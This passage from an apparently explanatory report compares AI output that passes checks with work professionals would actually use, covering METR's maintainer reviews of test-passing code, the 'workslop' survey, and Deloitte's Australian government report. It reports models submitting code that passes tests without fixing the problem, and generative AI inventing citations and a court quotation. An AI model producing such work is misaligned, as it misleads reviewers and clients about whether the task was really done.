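GDPval's precise requests give the model everything it needs, but at work, finding out what a client wants is often a large part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested shorter requests, averaging 42% of the original length, that left out details such as where to find figures in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the missing context.

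Newer models probably handle this better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the result. If the user doesn't reply, it continues with reasonable assumptions but waits before making decisions with serious consequences. This resembles the best approach to the hinge maker's question, but GDPval can't measure it because the model has no one to ask.

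GDPval also evaluates only the first draft. A manager usually comments on a draft and gets a revised version back, so a draft that is easy to correct can be more useful than one that is slightly better but hard to change. The test leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on specialised company software or on unwritten knowledge. Models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell as tasks got longer.

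### Code that passes its tests

Software makes it easier to compare correctness with practical use, because developers write automated tests to check whether a program works. In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a pull request. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the program. They are responsible for the code afterwards, so they care whether other people can understand and extend it.

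METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems, first compared on a small scale whether AI-written code passes tests and whether it is ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

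Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated these four would need an average of 26 minutes' further work. The original developers had taken about 78 minutes per task, so the code might still have saved a developer time, even though nobody would merge it as it stood. These are rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects.

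METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, of which 265 had passed the automated tests. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people, which the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them who had written each change.

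The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had merged all of them. So some of their rejections of AI code must reflect strictness or differences of opinion. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

The models made 475 attempts, and about 56% passed the tests. The maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or just over 30% after the adjustment. METR puts the average gap between passing and acceptance at 35 percentage points, or 24 with the adjustment. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the code that passed.

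The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points. METR's published ranges do not include this uncertainty, but there would still be a gap at the low end of that range.

### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some code contained bugs or did not fix the problem. Some fixed the problem but broke another part of the program. Other code worked but was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

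Code that doesn't fix the problem or that breaks something else is incorrect, even if it passes the tests. Only the code rejected for quality was correct but not something a professional would use. The 24-point gap therefore measures the difference between passing tests and being accepted, and it overstates the difference between correctness and practical use. It is still the clearest measurement of the two standards on the same work.

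Tests can also reject good code. METR had maintainers review a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns of the same fault in coding tests generally. Developers usually write tests to check one particular solution, so a different solution that works just as well can fail.

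METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 study, and this favoured the AI code. But the models were at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, while human developers can normally revise a change after a maintainer comments. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems.

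### Whether the gap is closing

The types of rejection changed as models improved:

| Model | Passed the tests, out of 95 problems | What maintainers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 (32%) | Starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 (54%) | Far more acceptable code, but also more that passed without solving the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 (63%) | Little rise in acceptance, but many more attempts whose only fault was poor quality |
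| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 (66%) | Mainly better code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 (64%) | Much weaker code quality than Anthropic's models |

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance, although this difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year and was even less certain. It was also reversed for one of the three projects.

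The gap between the share of code that passes and the share maintainers would accept can widen even if they accept the same fraction of passing code. If that fraction were always half, the gap would be 16 points for a model that passes 32% of the time and 33 points for one that passes 66%. The rise in the pass rate alone would be enough to produce the trend METR observed.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and current models program much better. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI sped up experienced developers, whereas early-2025 models had slowed them down. The true speedup was probably larger than measured, because some developers declined to take part or left out some of their work.

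Test designers have also begun to grade code by maintainers' standards. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what they would merge, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the results of such tests.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a program checks each change against hidden tests and the maintainer's rubric, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. HealthBench has no such rule, so a dangerous reply about warfarin could still score above zero.

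On OpenAI's launch page, GPT-6 Astra scores 53.3% on the 100 hardest FrontierCode tasks, against 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53.5% for Claude Fable 5. These are average rubric scores, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, so they can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed. The tasks are also harder than most of those in METR's study, where the human changes averaged about 17 lines of code. Repeating that study with the latest models would directly test whether the gap has narrowed.

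### Work that leaves the thinking to a colleague

Maintainers can reject a bad change, but an office worker who receives a poor report from a colleague often has to deal with it. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab call such material "workslop", which they define as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward (quoted in 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*). In this report's terms, workslop has high surface quality but little decision usefulness.

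The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the content they received at work was workslop. It came most often from colleagues at the same level (40%), but 18% went from staff to their managers.

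404 Media also reports that people who received workslop thought the colleagues who sent it were less creative, capable and reliable than before. Sending a polished but empty document may therefore save the sender time but reduce a colleague's trust in them.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees more than $9 million a year. The calculation appears to be:

$186 a month × 40% of 10,000 employees × 12 months = $8.9 million

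A share of 41% would bring the total to just over $9 million, so BetterUp probably rounded the 40%. BetterUp describes the $186 as a monthly cost "per employee", but it must be the cost for each employee who received workslop, because applying it to all 10,000 would give $22 million.

The estimate depends on people's memory of how often they received workslop and how long they spent on it, and on their guesses about whether a colleague had used AI. Someone who suspects AI whenever a report is vague would count some human work as workslop, and might not recognize good work that was made with AI.

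Even if the figures are accurate, $9 million is not the net cost of AI to the company, because the estimate leaves out the time senders saved and the benefits of AI work that colleagues found useful. It also doesn't subtract the cost of the bad reports people would have written without AI. If a sender saves three hours and a colleague loses two, the company gains an hour.

BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes it as a leadership coaching platform, and BetterUp's infographic about the survey presents its product as the solution. The answers may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to treat the dollar figure as an illustration until someone measures the time directly.

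The infographic attributes workslop to leadership. It recommends that managers understand how much work employees can handle, set clear expectations for using AI, and have people review work in a way that supports their own judgement. This is plausible, since an overloaded employee whose manager demands more use of AI has a reason to send whatever the model produces. The sender's incentive may matter just as much, because generating a ten-page report takes a few minutes and the reader does most of the work of finding out that it is empty.

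To tell these explanations apart, researchers could randomly assign teams to different conditions, such as a lighter workload or a requirement that senders check and sign off on AI work. They could then measure how much time recipients spend fixing the work they receive.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

A paying client can also miss false references in a polished report. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework. The system automates penalties for people on welfare, such as pausing their payments. CFO Dive reported that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000. The department published the report in July 2025.

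Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released include a journalist's enquiry from August 22, which lists several of the false references:

- The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither exists.
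- It cited a 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams that also doesn't appear to exist.
- It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used it to support a point about how to design the system. The enquiry says the article actually argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The false references had ordinary-looking titles, publishers and page numbers, so a reader who only checked that the report cited sources would have found nothing wrong. The Howard University scale for grounding has the same weakness as that check.

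The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. In a letter of September 8, the deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling the department that AI was the cause. Deloitte also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

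Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's original value. The department confirmed the refund in October. By then the department had published a corrected version of the report, from which Deloitte had removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025).

Deloitte said the corrections did not change any of the report's findings or recommendations. It based this on a review that it called independent, although its own chief risk officer directed the review. Deloitte could be right about the findings, because part of the work was an analysis of the system's code, and a finding that the software miscalculates a penalty would not depend on a law journal article.

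But if a recommendation still stands without its sources, it must rest on something else. Deloitte didn't explain in its letter what else supports the design principles for which the report had cited Carney's article. Rishniw had written that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis. To settle whether they do, someone outside Deloitte would have to trace each recommendation back to its evidence, and the released letters don't mention any such check.
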